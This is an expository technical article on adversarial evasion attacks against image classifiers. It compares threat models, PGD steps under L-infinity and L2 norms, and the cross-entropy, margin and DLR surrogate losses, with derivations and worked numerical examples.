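# Threat model and attack loss in adversarial evasion: how cross-entropy, margin and DLR attacks differ inside the same perturbation ball

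## The allowed changes and the search among them

An evasion attack is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier assign it the wrong class, without altering the classifier itself. Most research concerns image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can be enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the class that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave to a photograph by shifting every pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

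A classifier with K classes computes K scores for an input x, called logits and written $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and keeps their order, so the predicted class also has the largest probability. An adversarial example is an input within some fixed distance of x that the classifier gets wrong, although it gets x right. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

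Researchers measure a classifier's robustness mainly by attacking it, and the figure they get depends on which changes they allow and how well they search among those changes.

### The threat model

The threat model states what the attacker may do, knows and wants. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the first part as a set:

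$$\{z \in \mathcal{D} : d(x, z) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here d is a distance, epsilon (ε) is the budget, and $\mathcal{D}$ contains the valid inputs. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, $\mathcal{D}$ is the box of points with every coordinate in that range. The allowed set is a ball around x, cut off where it extends beyond the valid inputs. The distance is usually a norm of the perturbation δ = z − x. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ.

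Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the term "attack model" for the same idea. They specify the set of allowed changes first because this makes robustness a true-or-false claim that no change in the set fools the classifier.

The threat model also specifies the attacker's knowledge and goal. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model fully and can compute gradients through it. They also count any wrong class as a success, which makes the attack untargeted. A targeted attacker must cause one specific error, such as having a picture of a dog classified as a truck. This is harder in the same ball, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. White-box, untargeted attacks are the standard setting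 for comparing losses.

The budget is meant to be small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball. Croce and colleagues follow this principle in taking their values of ε from earlier work, and they concede that robustness to such small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient. Other threat models allow rotations or changes of colour. A budget can also cover a whole dataset. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study attackers who may perturb some images more than others, provided that an average over the data stays within the limit. The ordinary per-image ball is the limiting case of their setup, in which every image has the same cap.

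### From misclassification to a loss that has a gradient

Inside the ball, the attacker's exact aim is to maximise the 0–1 loss, which is 1 where the classifier errs and 0 where it does not. Gradient methods cannot maximise this loss directly. A slight shift of one pixel almost always leaves its value unchanged, so its gradient is zero, and at the decision boundary the value jumps, so the gradient does not exist. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give this discontinuity as the reason that both attackers and people training robust models use a smoother function instead.

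The attack searches the perturbation ball for an input that maximizes a surrogate loss. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. The DLR loss divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant does not change it.

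With a surrogate in hand, the usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which goes as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the input, by backpropagation.
3. Take a step of size α in a direction that raises the loss.
4. If the step has left the allowed set, move to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
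5. Check the classifier's prediction. If it is wrong, stop, because the attack has succeeded. Otherwise go back to the second step until the allotted iterations run out.
6. If they run out, start again from another random point, as often as the computing budget permits.

The attack climbs, despite the word "descent" in its name. For an L∞ ball, Mądry and colleagues write one iteration as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

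where y is the true class, L the surrogate loss and Π the projection. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, keep the two functions apart in their version of the algorithm. The surrogate supplies the gradients, while the 0–1 loss decides which point to keep. An attack can therefore succeed at a point that it merely passes through on its way up.

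An L∞ ball is a box, so projecting onto it only requires clipping each value to its own interval. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value of 0.50 may range from 0.469 to 0.531. A value of 0.99 may range only from 0.959 to 1, because 1 is the maximum brightness. Robey and colleagues use steps of 2/255, so a value that starts at its original level and always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps.

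For an L2 ball, the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer, keeping its direction. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards never lengthens δ, so the result stays in the allowed set, though it is not always the nearest allowed point.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single step of size ε from x. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner say that the method is designed to be fast rather than optimal, and report that several smaller clipped steps give better results.

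### What the norm settles

The two most common balls on CIFAR-10 are the L∞ ball with ε = 8/255 and the L2 ball with ε = 0.5, which are also the budgets on the RobustBench leaderboard. Their radii look incomparable, and in a sense they are. The L∞ ball is a hypercube with sides of length 2ε, as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it, and in 3,072 dimensions the corners of a hypercube lie a long way from its centre. A corner changes every value by 8/255, so its L2 distance from x is

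$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

The corners of the hypercube lie about three and a half times the L2 budget from its centre. Even a point drawn uniformly from the hypercube typically lies about 1.0 from the centre, which is twice the budget.

The L2 ball extends beyond the hypercube in other directions. An L2 attacker may concentrate the whole perturbation on one colour value of one pixel and change it by 0.5, which is half the full range and sixteen times the L∞ limit. The table lists a few perturbations and ignores the clipping of colour values to between 0 and 1.

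| Perturbation | L∞ size | L2 size | Inside L∞ ball (8/255) | Inside L2 ball (0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| All 3,072 values by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |

Neither ball contains the other. The L2 ball would contain the hypercube only if its radius were at least 1.74, and would fit inside it only if its radius were at most 0.031. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) derives the corresponding conditions for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. For L1, the larger threshold is n times the smaller, where n is the number of values, while for L2 it is √n times the smaller. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation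 Models*, use an L1 radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, far above 0.031 and far below the 96 needed to contain the hypercube.

Robust accuracy under one norm does not convert into robust accuracy under another, because a classifier may be robust everywhere in one ball and fail in the part of the other ball that lies outside it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* argues that, in general, no single decision boundary is optimally robust in all norms. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives a more positive result for linear classifiers. A linear classifier that is robust in both an L1 ball and an L∞ ball is also robust at every point between them (their convex hull), and that region contains a larger L2 ball than their union does.

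### The steepest step

The norm sets how far the attacker can move the input, and the norm and the loss together set the direction. The loss enters the search only through its gradient, and the norm affects how the attacker uses that gradient.

If g is the gradient of the loss at the current point, a small step δ changes the loss by roughly $g \cdot \delta$, the sum of $g_i \delta_i$ over all the input values. The best step with $\|\delta\| \le \alpha$ is the one that maximises this sum, and it depends on the norm.

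Under L∞, each $\delta_i$ can vary independently between −α and α. Each term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the sign of $g_i$ and magnitude α. The best step is therefore $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and the gain is $\alpha\|g\|_1$.

Under L2, α limits the length of the whole step δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2$, with equality when δ points along g. The best step is therefore $\alpha g / \|g\|_2$, the gradient scaled to length α, and the gain is $\alpha\|g\|_2$.

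*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) uses a Lagrange multiplier to derive the step for a general L_p norm. The step's size in each coordinate is proportional to $|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the step follows the gradient; as p grows, the exponent goes to 0 and all the sizes become equal. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that, for a smooth loss, the signed and the normalised gradient steps come within an error of order ε² of the maximum over the ball. This error is small in a tiny ball but can be large in a larger one, which is why PGD takes many short steps there. In network training, *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) likewise identifies sign descent as steepest descent under the infinity norm.

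A gradient of (6, 2, −3) has Euclidean length 7, so the L2 step is α(6/7, 2/7, −3/7). The L∞ step is α(1, 1, −1), which moves the second value as far as the first although the loss is only a third as sensitive to it. The two directions are about 25 degrees apart. In high dimensions, if the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the angle is about 37 degrees. Maini and colleagues observe more generally that the steepest direction can differ considerably from the gradient.

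With the usual step for an L∞ ball, two losses produce the same step wherever their gradients agree in sign, however much they differ in size. With the usual step for an L2 ball, they do so wherever their gradients point in the same direction. Two losses may therefore produce the same step in one ball and different steps in the other. This pairing of step and ball is a convention, and an attacker can also take L2 steps inside an L∞ ball. Gowal and colleagues count the sign function as part of the optimiser and note that the gradient can be normalised in other ways, such as dividing it by its L2 norm.

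Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign step to explain why small input changes can greatly alter a model's output. If a linear score has n weights of average absolute size m, the worst L∞ perturbation of size ε changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. For logistic regression, which is linear up to a final monotone function, a single sign step is exactly the worst perturbation in the box. Their logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after that step with ε = 0.25.

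Whether the L∞ or the L2 attacker is more dangerous depends on the classifier. If all 3,072 weights have the same absolute size m, then by the same formula the L∞ budget of 8/255 moves the score by 96m and the L2 budget of 0.5 moves it by 28m. If a single weight has size m and the rest are zero, the L∞ budget moves the score by only 0.031m and the L2 budget by 0.5m.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

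Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of test points on which the classifier predicts the right class for every perturbation in the allowed set. This set includes making no change, so a point the classifier already gets wrong counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

An attack cannot prove that a classifier withstands every allowed perturbation. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the classifier is not robust at that point, which anyone can verify by running the classifier on the image. If the attack finds none, one may still exist among the perturbations it did not try. The share of points that survive an attack is therefore at least as large as the true robust accuracy. Adding a second attack, and counting a point as broken if either one succeeds, can lower this estimate towards the true value but never raise it.

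Computing the exact value is possible for small networks but does not scale. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard for L_p balls, even with single-layer neural networks. Certification methods instead prove lower bounds, which are often well below the exact value.

One entry in the evaluation by Croce and colleagues shows how loose the upper bound on robust accuracy can be. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, left a model by Xiao and co-authors with a robust accuracy of 18.50%. One of the four is Square Attack, which makes random changes and needs no gradients. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on the same model and perturbation ball with 30 random restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. The true value is therefore at most 7.40%, and may be lower.

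A larger ε gives a larger ball that contains the smaller one, so the true robust accuracy falls or stays the same. Changing the loss leaves the ball, the classifier and the true robust accuracy unchanged. If a new loss lowers the measured robust accuracy from 50% to 45%, the earlier search had missed adversarial examples for 5% of the images. When two attacks search the same ball on the same model, the lower figure is always the more accurate one.

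This rule holds only when the ball is the same. RobustBench uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and figures from the two are not comparable. Gowal and colleagues report results on two public CIFAR-10 leaderboards, one with ε = 8/255 (about 0.0314) and the other with a slightly smaller ε of 0.031. The discrepancy probably matters little, but someone comparing attacks whose results differ by a tenth of a percentage point would want to remove it.

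### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD takes ε as given and asks whether the ball contains an adversarial example. Another family of attacks asks how far away the nearest one is:

$$r(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the classifier gets } x + \delta \text{ wrong}$$

Le and colleagues list DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attacks, Decoupled Direction and Norm, and Fast Minimum-Norm among the methods that search for small perturbations in this way. FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also minimises the norm.

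The two questions are closely related, because an adversarial example exists within ε exactly when r(x) is at most ε. Knowing r(x) for every test image would therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget ε, which is the share of images with r(x) greater than ε. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w, again ignoring the limits on pixel values, r(x) is the gap between the two logits divided by $\|w\|_1$ under L∞, or by $\|w\|_2$ under L2, the same norms that gave the gain of the steepest step.

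For a deep network, a minimum-norm attack finds an adversarial example that may not be the closest one, so its distance from x is at least r(x). If that distance exceeds ε, the evaluation counts the point as robust, even though a closer adversarial example may lie within ε. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, as with PGD.

A fixed-budget attack may use the whole ball and gains nothing by staying close to x, while a minimum-norm attack must keep searching after its first success because a nearer adversarial example might exist. Le and colleagues need the distances because their attacker has to decide which images can be misclassified with the smallest perturbations. Their algorithm uses bisection to move each misclassified point closer to the original. The fixed-budget form is more direct for comparing two losses at a stated ε. Average perturbation size can rank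 two attacks differently from their success at one budget.

### Two ways to miss an adversarial example

PGD can fail to find an adversarial example even when the ball contains one. One possible cause is an objective failure, where the classifier is correct at the point in the ball with the highest loss. Even a perfect optimiser would then finish at that point and miss the adversarial example.

Robey and colleagues trace this possibility to how surrogate losses entered machine learning. In training, the surrogate is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, so minimising it forces the error down too. An attacker maximises the surrogate instead, and raising an upper bound doesn't force the error up. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the conclusion that the maximisation "can fail to produce an adversarial example, even at optimality".

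The paper also gives an example small enough to check by hand. A linear classifier sorts points in the plane into three classes, and the attacker may move the point (0, −1), which belongs to class 1, by up to 0.8 in L2. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still predicts class 1. At roughly (0.57, −0.43), also inside the ball, the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so it predicts class 3. The true class has a probability of 0.38 at the first point and 0.40 at the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first point, which does not fool the classifier.

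The margin loss cannot fail this way. Robey and colleagues prove that if its maximum over the ball is positive, the maximising point is adversarial, and if the maximum is zero or negative, the ball contains no adversarial example. (They count a tie between logits as correct, while Le and colleagues count it as an error. The difference matters in proofs but hardly ever in experiments.) The proof assumes that the attacker has found the maximum over the whole ball, and nobody can guarantee that for a deep network.

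The other cause is search failure, in which the highest-loss point in the ball is adversarial but the optimiser never reaches an adversarial point. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear three-class classifier and a single input value that may move anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. The margin loss rises in both directions from x. It becomes positive at the left end, where the classifier errs, but stays below zero at the right end. PGD follows the slope from its starting point, so a start in the right half ends at x + ε with a correctly classified input. One random start succeeds 50% of the time, and two succeed 75% of the time. In a second example, the slope towards the adversarial end covers less of the interval, so two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

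More restarts, more iterations or a better step size can fix a search failure. A better optimiser does not fix an objective failure, and may make it worse by more reliably reaching a point that maximises the loss but is not adversarial. The attack can still succeed by chance if a random start or a point along the search path is adversarial.

The best early evidence on how often the search fails comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD on cross-entropy from 100,000 random starting points in the L∞ balls around a handful of images. The loss levelled off after a few iterations. The runs ended at many distinct points, far apart, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues concluded that attacks using only gradients are unlikely to find much higher maxima than PGD does, though isolated higher ones might exist. This conclusion concerns only how well the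 search maximizes cross-entropy. In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, even a search that reached the maximum would not return an adversarial example.

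## What each loss rewards: derivations and small examples

The rivals are the wrong classes, and the leading rival is the one with the largest logit. Whether the prediction is correct depends only on how the leading rival's logit compares with the true class's. Cross-entropy depends on all the rivals, the margin loss on the leading rival, and the DLR loss, at a correctly classified point, on the two rivals with the largest logits. Because of these differences, the losses can reach their maxima at different points of the same ball, and two attacks can move in opposite directions from the same starting point.

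### Cross-entropy and its gradient

Croce and Hein write the cross-entropy as $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Moving $z_y$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

Each wrong class contributes one term to the sum inside the cross-entropy loss, and that term grows as the class's logit rises relative to the true class's logit. Eight wrong classes with low logits can together contribute more than one with a high logit.

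The gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \, (\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y)$$

Each bracket is the direction that raises one rival class relative to the true class, and its weight is that rival's probability. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$, so the gradient is a weighted average of these directions, multiplied by $1 - p_y$.

The factor $1 - p_y$ shrinks the cross-entropy gradient when the classifier is confident and correct. At $p_y = 0.999$, for example, the factor is 0.001. A sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so this does no harm unless floating-point arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

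A targeted attack with cross-entropy raises $\log p_t$, where t is the target class, and its gradient is $\sum_{j \ne t} p_j (\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j)$. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) divides the path of such an attack into three regions. While some other class has a probability of at least 0.9, that class has nearly all the weight in the sum, so the attack mainly lowers its logit and raises the target's. Once no class reaches 0.9, the attack follows a weighted sum over many classes. When the target itself passes 0.9, the gradient approaches zero, but by then the attack has already succeeded. An untargeted attack has a small gradient at the start instead, when the classifier is still confident in the true class.

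### The margin loss and the probability margin

The margin loss and its gradient are

$$m = \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y, \qquad \nabla m = \nabla z_r - \nabla z_y$$

where r is the leading rival. This is one of the brackets in the cross-entropy gradient, with weight 1, and the other rivals have no influence until one of them takes the lead. At that point the gradient switches abruptly to a different bracket, which may point the opposite way.

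The loss goes back to seven objective functions that Carlini and Wagner compared in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wrote these functions for targeted attacks and intended each to be zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The sixth is the largest non-target logit minus the target's logit, with negative values set to zero. The second is the same except that it uses probabilities instead of logits.

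Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, return to probabilities with an untargeted loss that has no cut-off, the probability margin $p_r - p_y$. They also point out that the ordinary margin is the sum of two cross-entropy terms:

$$-\log p_y + \log p_r = z_r - z_y$$

The softmax denominator appears in both terms and cancels. An attack on the margin is thus an untargeted cross-entropy attack and a targeted one, aimed at the leading rival, added with equal weight. The probability margin adds the same two gradients with weights $p_y$ and $p_r$:

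$$\nabla(p_r - p_y) = p_y \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_r \nabla \log p_r$$

Xie and colleagues argue that untargeted cross-entropy explores many directions but does not easily concentrate on one, that the targeted form concentrates too early, and that a weighted mixture combines the benefits of both. Their algebra is right, but whether the mixture finds more adversarial examples depends on the network and can only be settled by experiment.

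### What a cross-entropy value tells about the prediction

Let a point have margin m, with K classes. The leading rival contributes $e^m$ to the sum inside the cross-entropy. Each of the other K − 2 rivals contributes something positive that is at most $e^m$. The whole sum therefore lies between $e^m$ and $(K-1)e^m$, and

$$\log(1 + e^m) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE} \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^m\big)$$

If the cross-entropy is below log 2, the lower bound implies $e^m < 1$, so m is negative and the prediction is correct. If it is above log K, the upper bound implies $e^m > 1$, so the prediction is wrong. Between log 2 and log K, the prediction may be correct or wrong. In terms of probabilities, a class with probability above 1/2 must be the most likely class, and a class with probability below 1/K must be less likely than some other class.

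With ten classes the undecided band runs from 0.693 to 2.303. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it runs up to 6.908.

An example from Robey and colleagues shows that the band cannot be narrowed at either end. In a ten-class version, the true class has probability 0.11 at one point, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The classifier is barely correct there, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. At a second point, the true class has probability 0.49, one rival has 0.51 and the other eight have 0, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who selects the point with the higher cross-entropy therefore keeps the first, even though only the second is misclassified.

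The bounds also limit when an objective failure can happen. Suppose the ball contains a point with a margin above log(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes. By the lower bound, the cross-entropy there exceeds log K, and no correctly classified point has a cross-entropy that high. The point that maximizes cross-entropy over the ball must then be adversarial. An objective failure can therefore happen only when the largest margin in the ball is positive but at most log(K − 1). When two attacks differ by a few points of robust accuracy, such balls may well account for the difference.

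The lower bound is the softplus of the margin. Carlini and Wagner's seventh objective applies softplus to their targeted margin, then subtracts log 2 so that the sign indicates whether the attack succeeds. Their first objective combines cross-entropy with a constant, but with more than two classes no constant can make the sign match success everywhere, because the undecided band contains both successful and unsuccessful points.

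With two classes the two bounds coincide and CE = log(1 + e^m). Differentiating gives

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = p_r \nabla m$$

and $p_r$ is positive. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy and margin then produce the same sign step at every point, and the same normalised L2 step. A two-class experiment in which they behave differently must owe the difference to rounding or to an optimiser that uses the gradient's length.

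### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein define the Difference of Logits Ratio as

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ lists the classes from the largest logit to the smallest. It needs at least three classes, since with two there is no third logit. Where the classifier is right, the true class comes first and the leading rival second, so the loss lies between −1 and 0. It equals 0 when the top two logits tie and −1 when the second and third tie.

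The gradient is easier to read with two gaps. Let a be the gap between the true class and the leading rival r, and b the gap between r and the third class s. At a correctly classified point the loss is −a/(a + b), and

$$\nabla \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{b\,(\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y) + a\,(\nabla z_r - \nabla z_s)}{(a+b)^2}$$

The first bracket is the margin's gradient. The second bracket raises the leading rival relative to the third class, which by itself does nothing to change the prediction. Near the decision boundary, a is small, so a DLR step is almost a margin step. Far from the boundary, when the second and third classes are close together, most of the weight goes to separating those two, and the step can lower the margin.

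Croce and Hein explain that the denominator biases the loss towards points where one rival is close to the true class and the third-ranked class is well behind. Suppose one point has top logits 0, −1 and −5 and another has 0, −0.5 and −0.6, with the true class first in both. The second point looks closer to misclassification by margin (−0.5 against −1), but the first looks closer by DLR (−0.20 against −0.83).

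The DLR loss is positive once the classifier misclassifies the input. If the true class has the third-largest logit, the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero, but by then the attack has already succeeded.

For a target class t, Croce and Hein use

$$\text{Targeted-DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The fourth logit prevents a flat spot. With the plain DLR denominator, a target in third place would give $(z_t - z_y)/(z_y - z_t) = -1$ wherever the true class leads, and the attack would have no slope to follow. Averaging the third and fourth logits restores the slope unless those two move together. The formula therefore needs four classes. Writing T for its value and E for its denominator, the gradient is

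$$\frac{\nabla z_t - \nabla z_y - T\,\nabla E}{E}$$

A positive value means that the target class t scores higher than the true class, so the prediction is wrong, though it may be a third class rather than t.

### Shifting and scaling the logits

Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the prediction nor any of these losses, since each depends only on differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by a positive number α also leaves the prediction unchanged, but its effect differs from loss to loss.

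| Loss | Value after multiplying all logits by α | Direction of the gradient | Fewest classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | changes | changes with three or more classes | 2 |
| Margin | α times as large | unchanged | 2 |
| Probability margin | changes | changes with three or more classes | 2 |
| DLR | unchanged | unchanged | 3 |
| Targeted DLR | unchanged | unchanged | 4 |

For cross-entropy, a large α concentrates the weights $p_j$ on the leading rival class, so the gradient direction approaches that of the margin loss. A small α spreads the weights almost evenly across all rival classes.

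Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to be invariant to both shifting and rescaling the logits. They object that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin loss's gradient. In exact arithmetic, rescaling by a constant α does not change the margin's sign step, so the objection applies only if there is rounding or the factor varies with the input.

Suppose a network multiplies its logits by a positive factor s(x) that varies with the input. The margin becomes s(x)m(x), with gradient $s\nabla m + m\nabla s$. At a correctly classified point m is negative, so the attack can raise the loss by making s smaller, which shrinks all the logits together without bringing the input any closer to misclassification. Cross-entropy has the same weakness, since shrinking the logits moves it towards log K. In the DLR loss, s(x) cancels at every point, so the attack gains nothing by changing it.

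### Two points around one image

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new attack, lists all ten logits for two points in the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around one image. The points come from a comparison of PGD on cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The classifier is right at one point and wrong at the other. The table gives the largest logits and the losses they imply.

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
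| --- | --- | --- |
| True class's logit | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Leading rival's logit | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Third-largest logit | 0.314 | −0.371 |
| True class's probability | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Leading rival's probability | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Other eight classes together | 49.5% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin | −0.402 | +0.503 |
| DLR | −0.36 | +0.13 |

Cross-entropy is higher at the point where the attack failed. The true class has less probability there, but the probability it lost was spread over many classes, so none of them exceeded it. At the successful point, nearly all of the lost probability went to one other class. The margin and DLR losses are both higher at the successful point.

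Both cross-entropy values fall well inside the undecided band, where cross-entropy alone does not determine the sign of the margin. By the same bounds, a cross-entropy of 1.196 with ten classes allows any margin from −1.36 to 0.84, and 1.057 allows any from −1.57 to 0.63.

The weights in the cross-entropy gradient show which direction an attack would step next. At the failed point, the leading rival has 29% of the total weight and the other eight have 71%. At the successful point, the leading rival has 88%.

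An attacker can shrink the gap by lowering the true class's logit or by raising the leading rival's. Either change alters all ten probabilities. Liu and colleagues derive the cosine of the angle between the two resulting directions:

$$\frac{p_y + p_r - \Phi}{\sqrt{(\Phi - 2p_y + 1)(\Phi - 2p_r + 1)}}, \qquad \Phi = \sum_k p_k^2$$

With more than two classes, the cosine between the direction that lowers the true class's score and the direction that raises the rival's is provably positive but below 1. The formula gives 0.51 for the failed point, an angle of about 59 degrees, and 0.98 for the successful point, or about 11 degrees. Lowering the true class is a good substitute for raising the rival only once a single rival has separated from the rest.

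Liu and colleagues put the incidence of such cases at 1.5% to 3%. They collected CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded, using three adversarially trained networks and three other attacks, and found between 173 and 215 images each time. The mean cross-entropy was 0.10 to 0.20 higher at PGD's final points than at the successful points.

These figures show that cross-entropy often ranks a failed point above a successful one. They do not show objective failure, which depends on the point with the highest cross-entropy in the whole ball. PGD may have missed an adversarial point in the same ball with even higher cross-entropy. Because the reported difference is a mean, the ranking may also be correct for some images. Establishing objective failure requires a case where the whole ball can be inspected.

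### Example A: cross-entropy peaks at a correct prediction

In this example, an attacker can change one input value of a ten-class classifier by d, where d is between −1 and 1. The true class's logit stays at 0. One rival class has logit −1 + 1.2d, and the other eight each have logit −1.5 − d. The rival overtakes the true class when d exceeds 0.83, while the other eight stay below the true class for every allowed d.

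Cross-entropy is convex in d because it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions of d, so its maximum is at an endpoint. At d = −1, the eight weak rivals have all risen to −0.5 and the cross-entropy is 1.786, but the classifier is still right. At d = +1, the single rival is at 0.2 and the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 1.057, below the 1.148 at the unperturbed input.

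This is an objective failure, and the gradient at d = 0 shows the cause. The leading rival has a probability of 0.117 and pulls to the right with slope 1.2. The eight others each have a probability of 0.071 and pull to the left with slope 1, but their combined probability is 0.566. The weighted pulls are 0.14 to the right and 0.57 to the left, so an attack on cross-entropy that starts at the original input moves left and ends at d = −1.

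Of the wrong classes, only the highest-scoring one affects the margin. The margin rises from −1 at d = 0 to +0.2 at d = +1, where the attack succeeds. The DLR loss also rises along this path, from −0.67 to +0.07.

Even in this example, the starting point affects whether a cross-entropy attack succeeds. Cross-entropy has its minimum at d = 0.635, and an attack that starts to the right of it, as about 18% of uniform random starts do, climbs to d = +1 and succeeds. With ten random starts, at least one reaches the adversarial region 87% of the time, although a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would never reach it.

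The margin loss has its turning point at d = −0.227, where the logits of the eight rivals equal that of the single rival, so 61% of random starts succeed. The DLR loss has the same success rate for a different reason. To the left of that point, the second- and third-largest logits are equal, so the loss is −1 throughout that region and the attack stays where it started.

### Example B: the leading rival is a dead end

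The next example has three classes and the same range for d. The true logit is again 0, and the two rival logits are −0.5 + 0.3d and −1 − 1.5d. The first rival has the higher logit of the two at the original input, but it reaches only −0.2 at d = +1, still below the true logit. The second rival overtakes the true class when d falls below −0.67.

The margin increases to the right of d = 0, where the leading rival slowly gains, so the margin attack moves that way. It ends at d = +1 with a margin of −0.2, and the classifier is still correct. A DLR attack ends at the same point. The cross-entropy gradient includes both rivals, and the trailing rival's slope is five times as steep, which outweighs its lower probability. The cross-entropy attack therefore moves left to d = −1 and succeeds.

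The table collects both examples.

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, d = −1 | 1.786 | −0.5 | −1.00 | correct |
| A, d = 0 | 1.148 | −1.0 | −0.67 | correct |
| A, d = +1 | 1.057 | +0.2 | +0.07 | wrong |
| B, d = −1 | 1.131 | +0.5 | +0.38 | wrong |
| B, d = 0 | 0.680 | −0.5 | −0.50 | correct |
| B, d = +1 | 0.642 | −0.2 | −0.08 | correct |

In Example B, every loss is highest at d = −1, which is adversarial. The margin and DLR attacks fail because their search climbs the wrong slope. From a uniform random start, they succeed only if they begin to the left of d = −0.278, where the trailing rival becomes the highest-scoring wrong class, which happens about 36% of the time. The cross-entropy slope changes direction at d = 0.616, so about 81% of its random starts succeed. With two random starts, the success rates are 59% for margin and DLR and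 96% for cross-entropy. These figures assume small steps, since a long step can jump over the dip between the two slopes.

The probability margin behaves like the ordinary margin from d = 0 in both examples, succeeding in A and failing in B.

Multiplying all the logits by four changes none of the predictions, but it changes the result of the cross-entropy attack in both examples. In Example A, the leading rival now outweighs the eight others at d = 0, so the attack moves right and succeeds, and the maximum of the cross-entropy shifts to the adversarial end. In Example B, the leading rival now outweighs the trailing rival, so the attack also moves right, but it fails where it had previously succeeded. At this scale, cross-entropy makes the same first move as the margin in both examples. The spread of a network's logits can therefore determine which loss looks stronger, even when the network's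 decisions stay the same.

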